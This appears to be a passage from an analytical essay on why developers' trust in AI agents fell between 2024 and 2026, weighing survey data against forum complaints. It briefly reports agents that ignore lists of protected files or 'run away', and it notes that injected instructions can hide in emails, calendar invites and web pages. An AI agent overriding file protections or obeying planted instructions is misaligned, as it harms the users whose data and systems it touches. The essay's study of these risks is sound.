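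Frequent users tend to trust AI more. In a survey that Stack Overflow (2026) published in March, 38% of daily users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users. Daily use may build trust, or people who trust AI may be more willing to use it every day. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because each person answered it only once.

Experience with agents also can't explain most of the general worry about them in 2025, because only 31% of respondents used them at the time. Even if all of those users had been worried, more than three-fifths of the worried respondents would have been non-users. These non-users may have been thinking of their employer's data or of what they had read. Using agents probably gave developers more specific things to worry about, such as a tool that ignores a list of protected files.

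### How far the warnings reached

Warnings alone do not appear to have been enough to get developers discussing prompt injection widely. Willison named it in September 2022, and OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had both warned about it by the end of 2023. Yet it was a minor topic in the Copilot comments, which run to March 2025. The filter on Reddit comments may have hidden some discussion there, but it can't explain why Hacker News had only scattered references.

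The warnings influenced some people who build agents. Practitioners who wrote about the "lethal trifecta" and Meta's Rule of Two adopted the specialists' terms, and some used them to decide what to build. This is close to the pattern in the table, but the group is much smaller than the users who complained on Reddit.

It is harder to rule out that specialists' warnings affected the wider public in early 2026. OWASP's list of risks for agents and David C's article both appeared in December 2025, just before the number of posts rose. Some Reddit users sounded like specialists. One listed emails, calendar invites and web pages among the places where an injected instruction could hide. That user could have learned this from a warning, a news story or another user. But most people who wrote about a runaway agent could tell without a specialist's help that it had gone wrong.

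### Could newcomers account for it?

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that use of AI was rising while trust in it was falling, as would happen if the new users were sceptics.

New users' distrust is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Suppose only AI users had answered the trust question. Of every 100 respondents in 2024, 62 used AI, and 31% of them, about 19, distrusted its accuracy. In 2025, 79 used AI, and 46% of them, about 36, distrusted it. If the original 62 had kept their opinions, all 17 new users would have had to distrust AI to account for the difference. Some existing users almost certainly became more distrustful too.

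However, Stack Overflow's 2025 question also went to people who didn't use AI, including the 16% of respondents who had no plans to. Non-users may well trust AI less. If the 2024 question went only to AI users, some of the apparent rise in distrust could come from asking a broader group in 2025.

Newcomers are a better explanation for the number of complaints about agents. In the 2025 survey, 14% of respondents used agents at work every day. By April 2026, 40% of developers did, according to a copy of a smaller Stack Overflow survey on the website traeai. The samples aren't strictly comparable, but if daily use nearly tripled, complaints could have too, even if each user was no more likely to complain. OpenClaw also attracted people who had never managed a server, and they may have had different worries from the developers who used agents first.

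New users and more capable agents together probably explain most of the growth in complaints on Reddit. Their effects can't be separated, because the same products brought in new users and gave existing users' agents more to do. None of these surveys or forum studies followed the same developers over time. A study that questioned a few hundred developers before they first used an agent, and again several months later, could measure how many had changed their minds. It would also need a comparison group that hadn't started using agents, to separate the effect of using them from the effect of headlines and warnings that both groups would have seen.
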